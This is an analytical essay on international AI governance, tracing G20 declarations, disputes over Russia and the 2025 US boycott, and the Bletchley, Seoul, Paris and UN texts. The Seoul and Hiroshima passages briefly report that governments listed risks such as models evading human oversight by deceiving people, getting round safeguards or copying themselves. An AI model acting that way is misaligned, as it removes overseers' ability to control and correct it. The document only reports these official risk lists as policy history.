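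The leaders' paragraph on AI omitted details that were in the digital ministers' declaration of the same year. Dawe and colleagues quote the ministers describing the AI they wanted small firms to adopt as fair, transparent, robust, accountable, "safe and secure" and protective of privacy. The leaders shortened this list to "trustworthy human-centered" AI but kept the business purpose at nearly full length. They were probably saving space, since the full list was available in the principles, but as a result their paragraph did not mention safety.

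That year, the G20 research ministers also offered to explore how the principles could apply to research and higher education. The leaders mentioned ethical principles for research in another paragraph but did not connect them to the AI principles.

### Bali, New Delhi and Rio

The Bali declaration of November 2022 has no paragraph on AI. Its digital passages cover connectivity, online safety, disinformation, data flows and digital skills. G20 leaders adopted it two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few heads of government thought AI needed their own attention.

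Ten months later, AI had its own section in the G20's New Delhi declaration (2023). Leaders listed issues that governments and companies had to address for AI to be responsible, including human rights, transparency, accountability, regulation, safety, bias, privacy and "appropriate human oversight". They reaffirmed the 2019 principles by name. They also promised "further discussions on international governance for AI", a subject that none of their earlier declarations had raised.

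The wording of the New Delhi section shows some compromises. Leaders wrote that the listed issues "must be addressed" but did not say by whom. They also promised a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach". The EU, which was then negotiating its AI Act, could point to "regulatory", while governments that preferred voluntary arrangements could point to "governance".

At Rio in November 2024, the leaders kept most of New Delhi's list and added subjects that mattered to Brazil and other developing countries. They addressed AI's effect on workers' rights and called for including developing countries' voices in international discussions and for help with building capacity. They cited UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI next to the G20's own principles. They also described the UN's role in AI cooperation as critical, "alongside other existing fora", a phrase that helped make the sentence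 acceptable to governments that did not want the UN in charge. The leaders then welcomed two UN General Assembly resolutions from the same year, one sponsored by the United States and one by China. The Biden administration, in its last weeks, accepted this treatment of the UN, but its successor took a different view within a year.

### Severe risks

None of these declarations mentions AI escaping human control, AI helping someone build a biological weapon, or any other catastrophic harm. The challenges the ministers listed at Tsukuba were changes in the labour market, privacy, security, ethics, new digital divides and the need for capacity building. The 2020 digital ministers wrote of possible effects on "the functioning of critical systems", which comes closer, but their leaders did not repeat the phrase. At Rome, the leaders mentioned "risks stemming from cutting-edge technologies" in a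 sentence about how scientists should conduct research, but did not connect these risks to AI.

The G20's silence on severe AI risks up to 2021 is hardly surprising, because AI systems were then too weak for most governments to take such dangers seriously. Its silence in 2023 is more significant. Less than two months after the New Delhi summit, most G20 governments accepted the word "catastrophic" in the Bletchley summit declaration, so they were evidently willing to sign such language elsewhere. The G20 prepared its AI wording in a working group on the digital economy, where officials dealt mainly with growth, access and consumer trust, and no host asked them to take up severe risks.

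Treating the 2019 principles as a fixed reference may have contributed. In May 2024 the OECD revised its own version, which now calls for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm. At Rio six months later, leaders reaffirmed the G20 AI Principles without adopting the OECD's changes, so the G20 annex still has the 2019 wording. Its strongest reference to human control is the "capacity for human determination", given as one example of a safeguard.

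### Brisbane, 2014

The first serious dispute over a member's attendance came before the G20 had any text on AI. After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, Australia's foreign minister, Julie Bishop, would not rule out barring President Putin from the summit her country was hosting in Brisbane that November. The BRICS foreign ministers replied from The Hague on 24 March that no member alone could determine the G20's character.

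On the same day and in the same city, the G7 leaders suspended their meetings with Russia in what was then the G8. They could do so because every member except Russia agreed. In the G20, four other members had just objected in writing, so Australia would have had to exclude Russia against their wishes.

The argument resumed in July, when a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board, including 38 who lived in Australia. Tony Abbott, the Australian prime minister, had stronger domestic reasons than any other leader to keep Putin out, and claiming the power to do so would have been popular at home. But in October he said that the G20 worked by consensus and that Australia had no right to turn a member away. This is the narrowest view of a host's powers that any G20 host has taken in such a dispute.

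Putin attended, faced hostile questions from several leaders and left before the summit ended. By including Russia, Australia got an agreed communiqué on growth, tax and banking, but this meant leaving out Ukraine, which had dominated the talks outside the formal sessions.

### The walkouts and "most members", 2022

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In March, President Biden said that Russia should be removed from the G20, and that if other members disagreed with removing it, Ukraine should be able to attend. China's foreign ministry replied that no member had the right to expel another. Indonesia, the host, kept Russia's invitation and also invited President Zelensky as a guest.

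At a finance meeting in Washington in April, American, British, Canadian and Ukrainian officials walked out when the Russian side spoke. In July the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, walked out of two sessions of the foreign ministers' meeting in Bali, where colleagues were criticising the invasion. Neither meeting issued a joint communiqué. These walkouts differed from a boycott because the officials came back and their governments went on negotiating. They mostly showed audiences at home that their ministers would not sit politely through the other side's speeches.

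Putin stayed away from the Bali summit in November and sent Lavrov. Many delegations expected no declaration, but the summit produced one. Russia allowed it, although TAG24's *G20 states adopt final declaration criticizing Ukraine war* reports that Moscow initially resisted the key sentence. According to Rappler's *G20 declaration leaders deplore Russian aggression against Ukraine*, three diplomats told Reuters that all members had approved the declaration, and a German delegate said the leaders had not changed the draft released the day before.

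The drafters made this possible by reporting members' positions instead of taking one. Leaders recalled that members had stated their views at the UN, and quoted a General Assembly resolution that "deplores in the strongest terms" Russia's aggression and demands its withdrawal. They added that "most members" strongly condemned the war and that there were "other views and different assessments of the situation and sanctions". Russia could accept each statement as a true description of what others had said.

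Newspapers made the declaration sound stronger than it was. The Jakarta Post's *G20 summit deplores war in Ukraine in strongest terms* (2022) and Rappler both reported that the G20's leaders had deplored the aggression, but the declaration attributes that condemnation to the UN General Assembly. The Jakarta Post also took "most members" as a sign that Russia opposed the wording. Russia surely did, but the phrase doesn't identify who else did. China and India had both abstained at the UN, and either could tell Moscow that it was not among the "most" and tell Washington that it had not objected.

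The formula stretched consensus a little, since members at Bali agreed on a description of their disagreement instead of a shared position. This allowed the leaders to adopt everything else. Kompas' *Bali Declaration Highlights Ukrainian War, Economic Impacts as G20 Summit Ends* (2022) counted 52 paragraphs from the leaders in a document of 1,186 pages, most of them attachments, chair's summaries and reports from the year's meetings.

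Bali was the only G20 summit from 2018 to 2024 whose declaration had no paragraph on AI. Indonesia's choice of subjects explains this better than the war in Ukraine does. Indonesia's priorities for the digital working group were connectivity, digital skills and data flows, and leaders agreed on wording for all three. If the war had blocked digital cooperation in general, they would not have agreed on those either.

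### Xi and Putin stay away from New Delhi, 2023

Xi Jinping had attended every G20 summit since becoming China's president in 2013, in person or by video, but he missed New Delhi in September 2023 and sent Premier Li Qiang without a public explanation. Putin, who had been under an International Criminal Court arrest warrant since March, sent Lavrov again. India is not a member of the court, so the warrant alone would not have obliged it to arrest him. Both countries still sent ministers to the summit and negotiators to the drafting sessions, so neither absence was a boycott.

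Those negotiators obtained a softer text on the war. China and Russia had refused for months to repeat the Bali language at ministerial meetings. At New Delhi, leaders dropped the statement that most members condemned the war, and they cited the UN resolutions only by number, without quoting the General Assembly on Russian aggression. They replaced this language with general rules that "all states" should follow, including a ban on using force to seize territory. Ukraine's foreign ministry responded that the G20 had nothing to be proud of. Western governments defended the text by arguing that everyone would know the rule referred to Russia, because it was the only member that had invaded another country to take its land.

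Putin was absent from both the Bali and New Delhi summits, so his attendance cannot explain why their paragraphs on Ukraine were quite different. The change depended on what Russia's and China's negotiators would accept and how much Western governments would concede to avoid a failed summit under India's presidency.

The dispute over Ukraine did not affect the G20's text on AI. When the digital ministers met in Bengaluru in August, India published an agreed outcome document on digital policy and put the disputed language on Ukraine into a chair's summary, so the AI text could go to the leaders without a settlement on the war. Three weeks later, the leaders adopted a section on AI that was longer than anything they had written on the subject before, although Xi Jinping, president of the country with the second-largest AI industry, was absent. His absence might have made a difference if leaders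 had tried to settle something that only he could approve, such as a limit on Chinese AI development, but nobody had proposed anything like that.

### Argentina's reservations at Rio, 2024

The dispute at the Rio summit in November 2024 came from a president who attended, Javier Milei of Argentina. He had taken office in December 2023, promising to shrink the state, and in October 2024 his government had refused to join a G20 ministerial statement on women's empowerment. At Rio he let the leaders' declaration pass, but his office announced that Argentina dissociated itself from everything in it connected with the 2030 Agenda, the UN's programme of development goals. His office objected to, among other things, limits on free speech on social media, global institutions that infringe on national sovereignty, and the idea that more state intervention is the way to fight hunger.

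Brazil did not reopen the text. Milei could have blocked it or demanded his own paragraph, as the United States had done on climate in 2018. Instead, he objected outside the document, which spared him the blame for a failed summit and still let him tell his supporters that he had not given in.

It is unclear how much of the AI passage Argentina's reservations cover. Argentina did not object to AI wording as such, and Milei was courting American technology companies at the time. But the leaders had linked AI to sustainable development and given the UN a critical role, both of which come close to what he rejected. On a strict reading, then, Argentina dissociated itself from part of the AI text. The other members left the AI paragraphs unchanged, and Argentina made its reservations in a separate statement, so they do not appear in the declaration.

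## AI summits, the G7, BRICS and the UN, 2023 to 2025

By the time Argentina stated its reservations at Rio, the G20 was one of several places where governments wrote about AI. ChatGPT had made the subject urgent for heads of government, but the G20 left it mostly to digital-economy officials, and Russia could block any text there. In the G7, governments had fewer members to satisfy when addressing the developers of the strongest models. Britain, South Korea and France could each hold a summit on whichever aspect of AI interested it. Most developing countries belong to neither the G20 nor the G7, but all of them have a seat at the UN.

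### The G7's code for companies

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 and led the Hiroshima process, the group's talks on advanced AI. Officials wrote guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. G7 leaders (2023) welcomed both documents on 30 October, two days before the first AI summit opened in England, and planned to update them as the technology changed.

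The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance", so no government has to enforce it. It covers generative AI and foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, lists the 11 actions companies should take under the code, which include identifying risks, watching for weaknesses after release, reporting publicly, keeping systems secure and helping people recognise AI-generated content. The dangers mentioned in the code include models that copy themselves or help people make biological weapons.

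The G7 code is more specific than the G20 AI Principles, which ask for safe systems without describing the work involved. An outsider can at least check whether a company has published a report. In line with veto-player theory, the G7's small and like-minded membership is probably part of the explanation. Another part may be that the code places the work on companies. In 2019, G20 ministers similarly gave firmer support to the principles for companies than to the recommendations for governments.

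China had no part in the drafting, and the G7 leaders called the rule of law and democratic values their shared principles. A "Friends Group" later let other countries support the process without joining the G7, but neither the process nor the group brought in Chinese developers.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government limited its 2023 AI Safety Summit to 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. These include the United States, China and 13 of the G20's other 17 member countries, all but Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa.

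The governments counted both general-purpose models and some narrower systems with dangerous abilities as frontier AI. They wrote that people might deliberately misuse such systems, or that developers might fail to keep them in line with human intentions. They were most worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and wrote that there was "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the models' most significant capabilities.

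In that sentence, governments officially recognized a severe danger, but they committed themselves to little. They did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was or say what would count as one. They promised to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. Their joint agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks and for each country to write its own risk-based policies. They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing. None of this required the United States or China to change its laws.

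Much of the rest of the Bletchley text came from the G20. Its list of issues is nearly the same as the one in the New Delhi declaration, with "needs to be addressed" in place of "must be addressed". Negotiators also allowed each country to classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", qualifiers that G20 ministers used again at Chapel Hill in 2026. So the drafters added a paragraph on frontier AI to wording that most of these governments had already accepted.

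The same paragraph might not have passed in the G20, even if a host had proposed it. Russia was absent from Bletchley, but the G20 would have needed its consent. Russia might have asked for something unrelated in return, though how it would have responded is unknown.

### Three texts from Seoul

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Different groups adopted different texts there, so there is no single list of signatories.

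The leaders met by video on the first day of the Seoul summit. Ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All eleven supported cooperation between AI safety institutes (public bodies that test advanced models) and promised to protect democratic values. They mentioned the responsibility of frontier developers but did not describe any specific catastrophe.

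The next day, twenty-seven countries and the EU went further in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Their examples of severe risk included a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission. Ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

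China, Brazil and Ireland attended Bletchley but are missing from the Seoul ministers' list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. China's absence does not necessarily mean it rejected the more detailed language, since Ireland was also missing despite having no known objection to the subject and belonging to the EU, which did join. The statement also had support well beyond the West, including from India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia.

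Sixteen companies made the third set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each would publish a framework for measuring the risks of its frontier models and define the point at which a severe risk became intolerable. If it could not keep a model below that point, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China, whose government joined neither of the summit's official texts.

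The promise to stop is the firmest commitment in any of the summit texts, but each company sets its own threshold. It takes advice from its home government only "as appropriate" and faces no penalty for setting the threshold too high. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the summits' scientific report, welcomed the commitments and said they needed to be accompanied by regulation. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. According to CSIS, many of the companies had done what they promised by the Paris summit.

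### Paris, February 2025

France dropped "safety" from the summit's name and called it the AI Action Summit. President Macron and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, hosted it together on 10 and 11 February 2025. CSIS reports that more than 1,000 participants came from over 100 countries. The main subjects were investment, culture, the environment and access to AI for poorer countries.

About 60 governments, including China, India and France, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs, while the Law Gazette counts 60 national governments plus the EU and the African Union. The declaration is short and contains few concrete actions. Signatories agreed to launch a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest, to pay more attention to AI's effects on the environment, and to connect research centres that study its effects on jobs.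 The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes their call for AI to be "safe" and "secure and trustworthy". These terms are general, and the signatories did not repeat the Bletchley warning of catastrophic harm.

#### The American refusal

The United States attended but did not sign, and it declined to explain why, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS relays reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This is plausible, since the Trump administration was removing similar language from its own policies, but the explanation is second-hand.

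Vice President JD Vance spoke at the summit and never mentioned the declaration. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. He made four main points:

- American AI should remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States should be other countries' preferred partner.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
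- AI must be free of ideological bias, and governments must not use American AI for censorship.
- AI should make workers more productive instead of replacing them.

Vance's argument against safety rules was partly about competition. He said that established companies often ask for regulation because it protects them from newcomers, and that governments should check who benefits. He criticised two European laws, the Digital Services Act on online content and the GDPR on personal data. He also warned countries against buying subsidised technology from authoritarian governments, which CSIS took as a reference to China.

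Vance asked for international rules that encourage AI development, and near the end of his speech he acknowledged that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window". He mainly criticized binding European laws, but the declaration was not binding. The speech therefore describes the administration's outlook better than it explains the refusal to sign.

#### The British refusal

The British government, by contrast, explained that it agreed with much of the declaration but found it unclear about how global governance would work in practice and too weak on the harder questions of national security. Twycross (2025), a minister in the House of Lords, repeated this explanation in a letter to another peer five months later. She pointed out that the UK had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, and that it still intended to introduce AI legislation.

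Observers doubted that this explanation was complete. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the text the government could disagree with. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the decision as a chance to keep working closely with American partners. Downing Street denied following Washington's lead and said the decision was about "our own national interest".

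The official reason fits British policy. The UK had focused the first summit on severe risks, and days after Paris it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. But governments often sign weak texts and then ask for more. If the declaration's only fault was that it did too little, signing it would have done Britain almost no harm, whereas signing without the United States might have annoyed the new administration. Britain probably declined partly to avoid that, though nobody in government has said so.

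#### From safety to investment

France used the summit to attract money. Macron announced commitments of more than €109 billion for AI in France over the next few years, and contrasted his country's nuclear power with Trump's enthusiasm for drilling. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke after Vance had left and announced that a new initiative, InvestAI, would add €50 billion to the €150 billion pledged by companies and investors.

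CSIS observes that Macron described a European model of AI in terms of intellectual property, creativity and protecting children, but left out fundamental rights and safety, which the EU had stressed when it wrote its AI Act. He still supported regulation, and the BBC reported him as saying, "We need these rules for AI to move forward." The United States and France disagreed about European law but wanted much the same subject for the summit.

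People who worked on severe risks met elsewhere in the city. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes hastily organised hotel sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio had coordinated and published a week earlier, was discussed in a back room. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from advanced AI, urged countries not to sign the declaration. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity.

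The thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul were among the things left out of the Paris declaration's concrete actions. The American refusal to sign cannot explain this. Without the United States, the other countries could have agreed on a stricter text, as in the earlier example where member A stays away, but the Paris declaration contained less on severe risk than the Bletchley declaration, which the Biden administration had accepted. The organisers' draft, which had leaked by the first morning, was already vague, according to RUSI. France wanted a broad, optimistic summit, and it had invited so many countries that agreement on anything precise would have been difficult.

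### The UN panel and dialogue

UN members had meanwhile started a process that was open to all of them. In September 2024 they adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology in which they decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Negotiating how these would work took eight months, and the General Assembly adopted the result on 26 August 2025.

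Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The UN secretary-general proposes the experts and the Assembly appoints them. Each year the panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts and publishes a report. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can't tell governments which laws to pass.

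The dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary that, like a G20 chair's summary, commits nobody else. The text could become more ambitious after the second meeting, due in New York in 2027, because the co-chairs will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities.

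Military AI is outside the remit of both the panel and the dialogue. That limit already appears in a July draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), so it was not a last-minute concession. The General Assembly also did not mention frontier AI or catastrophic harm. The dialogue's subjects include safe systems, "robust human oversight", human rights, open models and the lack of computing power in developing countries. The panel may write about severe risks but is not required to.

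Iraq spoke for China and the Group of 77 (G77), the main coalition of developing countries at the UN. The *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) calls help with building capacity the G77's first priority. The coalition also wanted a meaningful role in nominations, a clear outcome from the dialogue and assurance that the new bodies would last. The EU cared most about the panel's scientific independence and participation by people outside government, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

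The resolution gave each bloc part of what it asked for. Governments may nominate experts, but the secretary-general only has to give their nominations "due consideration", which suits the EU better than the G77. The resolution refers to capacity-building throughout but provides little money for it. The UN must support the panel and the dialogue from existing resources, and donors may add voluntary contributions. The Assembly also left open whether both bodies will continue on the same terms after it reviews them in its 82nd session, which begins in 2027.

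All the original BRICS countries except Russia negotiated through the G77's bloc. Brazil, India and South Africa belong to it, and China works alongside it. The bloc stressed both national sovereignty and inclusion, so its members could ask for a larger UN role without inviting the UN to supervise their own AI policies.

The United States let the resolution pass without a vote, although on the same morning it demanded a vote on cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, and cast the only vote against. Four weeks later, on the day before the dialogue's ceremonial launch, Kratsios gave his Security Council speech against centralised control of AI. He also rejected "global governance" of AI in the speech, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can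 control anything, so his objection makes more sense as a warning about what they might become.

### Who accepted what

| Text | Participants | Does it name severe risks from frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | G7 governments wrote it for companies to follow | Yes, including weapons and self-copying models |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Yes, as potentially "catastrophic" |
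| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, without China | Only the responsibility of frontier developers |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Yes, with examples |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, one of them Chinese | Yes, but each company sets its own threshold |
| Paris declaration, February 2025 | About 60 governments, including China; the United States and the UK attended but did not sign | No |
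| UN resolution, August 2025 | Open to all 193 UN members; adopted by consensus | No |

### Choosing a forum or keeping work going

Having several forums could help in two ways. A government might use whichever one suits it and ignore the rest, or work that fails in one forum might continue in another. Either pattern would produce a long list of AI texts like the one above, so the length of the list is not evidence for one over the other.

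Some governments seem to be choosing among forums and agreements. At the Paris summit, Britain signed two agreements but refused the main one. Afterwards, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits. They preferred to concentrate on the UN's compact and panel and on the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that work with experts. The United States fits this pattern less well. In 2025 it turned down the Paris declaration and attacked the UN's role, but it did not take its own ideas to a rival forum until it took over the G20 presidency in December.

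We can tell whether one forum can stand in for another only by following particular tasks. The International AI Safety Report is the best evidence that it can. Ministers in Seoul had looked forward to the final edition, and more than a hundred contributors finished it even though the next host had lost interest in safety. The UN panel also went ahead after the summits turned towards investment.

The thresholds for severe risk did much worse. Ministers had announced a plan to develop proposals, but France did not take it up, and neither did any other forum in the table. That left only individual companies working on thresholds, each with its own framework and idea of an intolerable risk. The thresholds did worse because a shared threshold needed another negotiation between governments, while scientists could finish a report without any further agreement. If this explanation is right, having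 more forums does more to protect research than to protect commitments.

The host's change of subject displaced the thresholds, so none of these cases shows what happens when a single government blocks a text. When one does, the decision rule probably matters more than the number of forums. In the General Assembly, unlike in the G20, one member's objection only forces a vote. In February 2026 the United States opposed the appointment of the panel's experts and lost by 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

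More forums also mean more meetings to staff. A large ministry can send separate teams to Paris, Geneva and New York, but a small one may have to choose and miss some of the drafting. The General Assembly recognised this problem when it asked donors to make voluntary payments so that developing countries' representatives could travel to the panel and the dialogue.

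## The US boycott of the Johannesburg summit, November 2025

The United States chose to miss the last drafting round before the Johannesburg summit, unlike small ministries, which miss such sessions because they have nobody to send. It told South Africa, the host, that the other members could not issue a joint text without it. *G20 summit closes in South Africa after U.S. absence* (Bartlett, 2025) describes the US absence as the first American boycott of a G20 leaders' summit. South Africa still got a declaration, with a four-paragraph section on AI, but the US and South African governments disagreed about whether the G20 had agreed to it.

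### The allegations and the agenda

Before the boycott, Bartlett reports, President Trump alleged that South Africa was seizing land from its white owners and tolerating the murder of Afrikaners, a white minority descended mainly from Dutch settlers. In May 2025, he confronted President Cyril Ramaphosa on camera at the White House, claiming that white farmers were the victims of a genocide.

The genocide claim is baseless. South African police recorded 26,232 murders in 2024, of which 44 were linked to farming communities. Eight of those 44 victims were farmers. In February 2025 the Western Cape High Court called the idea of a white genocide "clearly imagined and not real" in a case about a bequest to a white-supremacist group. Cocks, Payne and colleagues also call the claim false in *G20 summit adopts declaration despite US boycott*. Ramaphosa had signed a law in January 2025 that allows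 land expropriation without compensation in some cases, but the government had taken no farms under it.

The Trump administration also disliked South Africa's agenda for the G20. South Africa had chosen "solidarity, equality, sustainability" as its theme, and its priorities included debt relief, disaster recovery and money for cleaner energy. In February Secretary of State Marco Rubio refused to attend the foreign ministers' meeting, dismissing the theme as diversity policy and climate change. This policy disagreement would have made it difficult to agree on a joint text even if Trump had never mentioned Afrikaners.

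### From partial absence to boycott

American officials still took part in the G20's trade and investment group in 2025, according to *South Africa's G20 Presidency in a Fragmented World* (Ramburuth, Muthayan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work for the Institute for Economic Justice, a South African think tank that sat in on the negotiations as a partner of the host's sherpa team, so they knew the talks well but were hardly neutral. They also report that the United States, Argentina, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye did not associate themselves with the chair's summary on energy.

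Trump first said that Vice President Vance would go to the summit in his place, then announced on 7 November that no American official would attend. The African Mirror's *US attempts to derail historic African G20 summit based on false claims* reports that Washington sent a diplomatic note on 15 November withdrawing from both the summit and the sherpas' meeting of 16 to 19 November. New Vision's *South Africa rejects US opposition to G20* (2025) quotes the note's central sentence: "we cannot support consensus on any documents negotiated under your Presidency".

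The note also required any document South Africa published to be a chair's statement, so that it would reflect the absence of consensus, according to Buenos Aires Times' *United States warns South Africa not to issue G20 statement at summit* (2025). Chrispin Phiri, a spokesman for the South African foreign ministry, replied that his government could not allow "coercion by absentia". American officials also tried to pressure allies into refusing a declaration, according to TimesLIVE's *Uncharted waters for South Africa's G20* (2025), which does not name the allies.

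Not all the remaining members insisted on a declaration. Brazil's negotiator said there must be one, while a European official told Bloomberg that either a declaration or a chair's statement would do. *G20 sherpas reach agreement on a Leaders' Declaration ahead of Johannesburg Summit* (Fabricius, 2025) reports that some members had preferred a strong chair's statement to a weak declaration. The sherpas began on Sunday 16 November and finished at 8.30 on Friday morning, after negotiating through the night.

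### Argentine and Saudi objections

Even without the United States, some participating governments disagreed with South Africa. ISS Today's *On paper, it was Africa's G20*, an analysis from the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, describes Argentina as Washington's proxy. Argentine negotiators tried to block consensus on gender equality and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, while Saudi Arabia tried to obstruct agreement on renewable energy.

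Other accounts support most of this. Daily Maverick's *Inside the adopted G20 declaration* (2025) describes negotiators bargaining over how many times "gender" and "all women" could appear in the text. Russia joined the Saudis in resisting stronger language on climate, and also resisted it on Ukraine.

"Proxy" may be too strong a word for Argentina. President Milei's government had already rejected a G20 text on women and dissociated itself from the development goals in 2024, while Joe Biden was still in office. Saudi Arabia, as an oil exporter, needed no encouragement from Washington to oppose a text on renewables. Both governments would probably have raised these objections even if an American delegation had attended, though they might have let the Americans make more of the argument.

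None of these accounts mentions AI as a sticking point in the final week. The sherpas had many harder subjects to negotiate, and they could take much of their AI wording from earlier declarations.

### Adoption on the first morning

On Saturday 22 November, Ramaphosa asked G20 leaders to adopt their declaration at the start of the summit, although they normally do so at the end. He thought the session had moved behind closed doors, but the cameras were still running when he called for a show of hands. His foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, tapped him on the shoulder, and the sound cut out. A source in the room told Daily Maverick that the leaders adopted the text "without objection".

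The presidency described the change in timing as a convenience. Ramaphosa's spokesman, Vincent Magwenya, said in SAnews' *G20 Leaders' Summit adopts declaration* (2025) that leaders had favoured it in bilateral talks the day before. According to ISS Today, Ramaphosa wanted to pre-empt an expected Argentine rejection of the declaration. Both explanations could be true, since leaders who wanted a declaration had good reason to support timing that protected it.

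Soon afterwards, Argentina's foreign minister, Pablo Quirno, told the summit that his country could not endorse the declaration. He spoke for Argentina because Milei had stayed away in solidarity with Trump. The Citizen's *Argentina cannot support G20 Leaders' Summit declaration* quotes him as saying that members should recognise when they have not reached consensus instead of proceeding anyway. He also objected to the treatment of the Middle East, which the leaders mention once, in a list of places, including the "Occupied Palestinian Territory", where they will work for a just and lasting peace.

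Neither complaint was about AI, but Argentina's covers the declaration's AI section along with everything else. In *The Argentine Republic did not join the final document* (2025), its Foreign Ministry disputes the adoption itself, whereas at Rio a year earlier Argentina had let the declaration pass and specified which parts it rejected.

### Two accounts of consensus

The United States held that a G20 text needs the agreement of all members, including one that has refused to negotiate. A senior official told Reuters it was "shameful" for South Africa to depart from the practice of issuing only consensus texts. The White House spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, accused Ramaphosa's government of using its G20 presidency as a weapon against the group's founding principles.

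South Africa replied that consensus is a matter for the members who take part. Its sherpa, Zane Dangor, called the situation unprecedented because a key member had chosen to stay away and the others had to reconsider what consensus meant in an informal body. Molefe reports in *Argentina raised objections to G20 Leaders' Declaration, but did sign final text* that Dangor said every paragraph had overwhelming support.

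South African officials described the agreement inconsistently. Magwenya called the adoption unanimous, but Ramaphosa spoke of "overwhelming consensus", which implies somebody disagreed. One government spokesman said all but one of the countries present had endorsed the declaration, while Phiri said Argentina had signed it. G20 leaders do not normally sign declarations, so Phiri probably meant Argentina had not blocked the adoption.

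South Africa also used the term "sufficient consensus". *What the G20 Summit Declaration Means* (Gu, 2025) contrasts this with the G20 tradition, in which consensus means that no member in attendance objects. The term goes back to the talks that ended apartheid in the early 1990s, when Ramaphosa was the African National Congress's chief negotiator. In practice, it meant that agreement between his party and the governing National Party was enough, so smaller parties could not hold up the process. In 2025 South Africa used it to proceed without the United States, the G20's largest economy.

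South Africa has the better argument about the American absence. If a member could veto a text without attending, any government could stop the G20's work without proposing alternatives or making concessions. But the United States had objected in writing a week before the summit, so nobody could treat its absence as consent. South Africa could fairly say only that the leaders who attended had agreed to the declaration.

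Argentina's case is harder to dismiss because it attended and had negotiated for days. South African officials told Reuters that the Argentine delegation quit the talks just before the envoys settled the draft. If nobody objected when Ramaphosa called for hands, the text passed by the G20's usual test. But if he moved the adoption forward because he knew Argentina would object, he followed the rule in form while avoiding its purpose. Much depends on whether Quirno had a real chance to speak before the leaders raised their hands, and this is unclear from the published accounts.

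The negotiators made some changes to the text to account for the US absence. They replaced the draft title, "G20 Johannesburg Leaders' Declaration", with "G20 South Africa Summit: Leaders' Declaration", and changed the opening words to "We, Leaders of the G20, who gathered in Johannesburg". But in the conclusion, leaders reaffirmed that the G20 works by consensus with all members "participating on an equal footing", a principle that the US and South Africa could cite against each other.

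### The handover

By custom, the host passes the presidency to the next leader at the closing session. Two days before the summit, Ramaphosa said the United States had changed its mind about taking part "in one shape, form or other". In the letter that Fabricius saw, the embassy said only that it wanted its acting ambassador, Marc Dillard, to attend the handover ceremony with seven support staff. The White House denied any change and said that Ramaphosa was "running his mouth".

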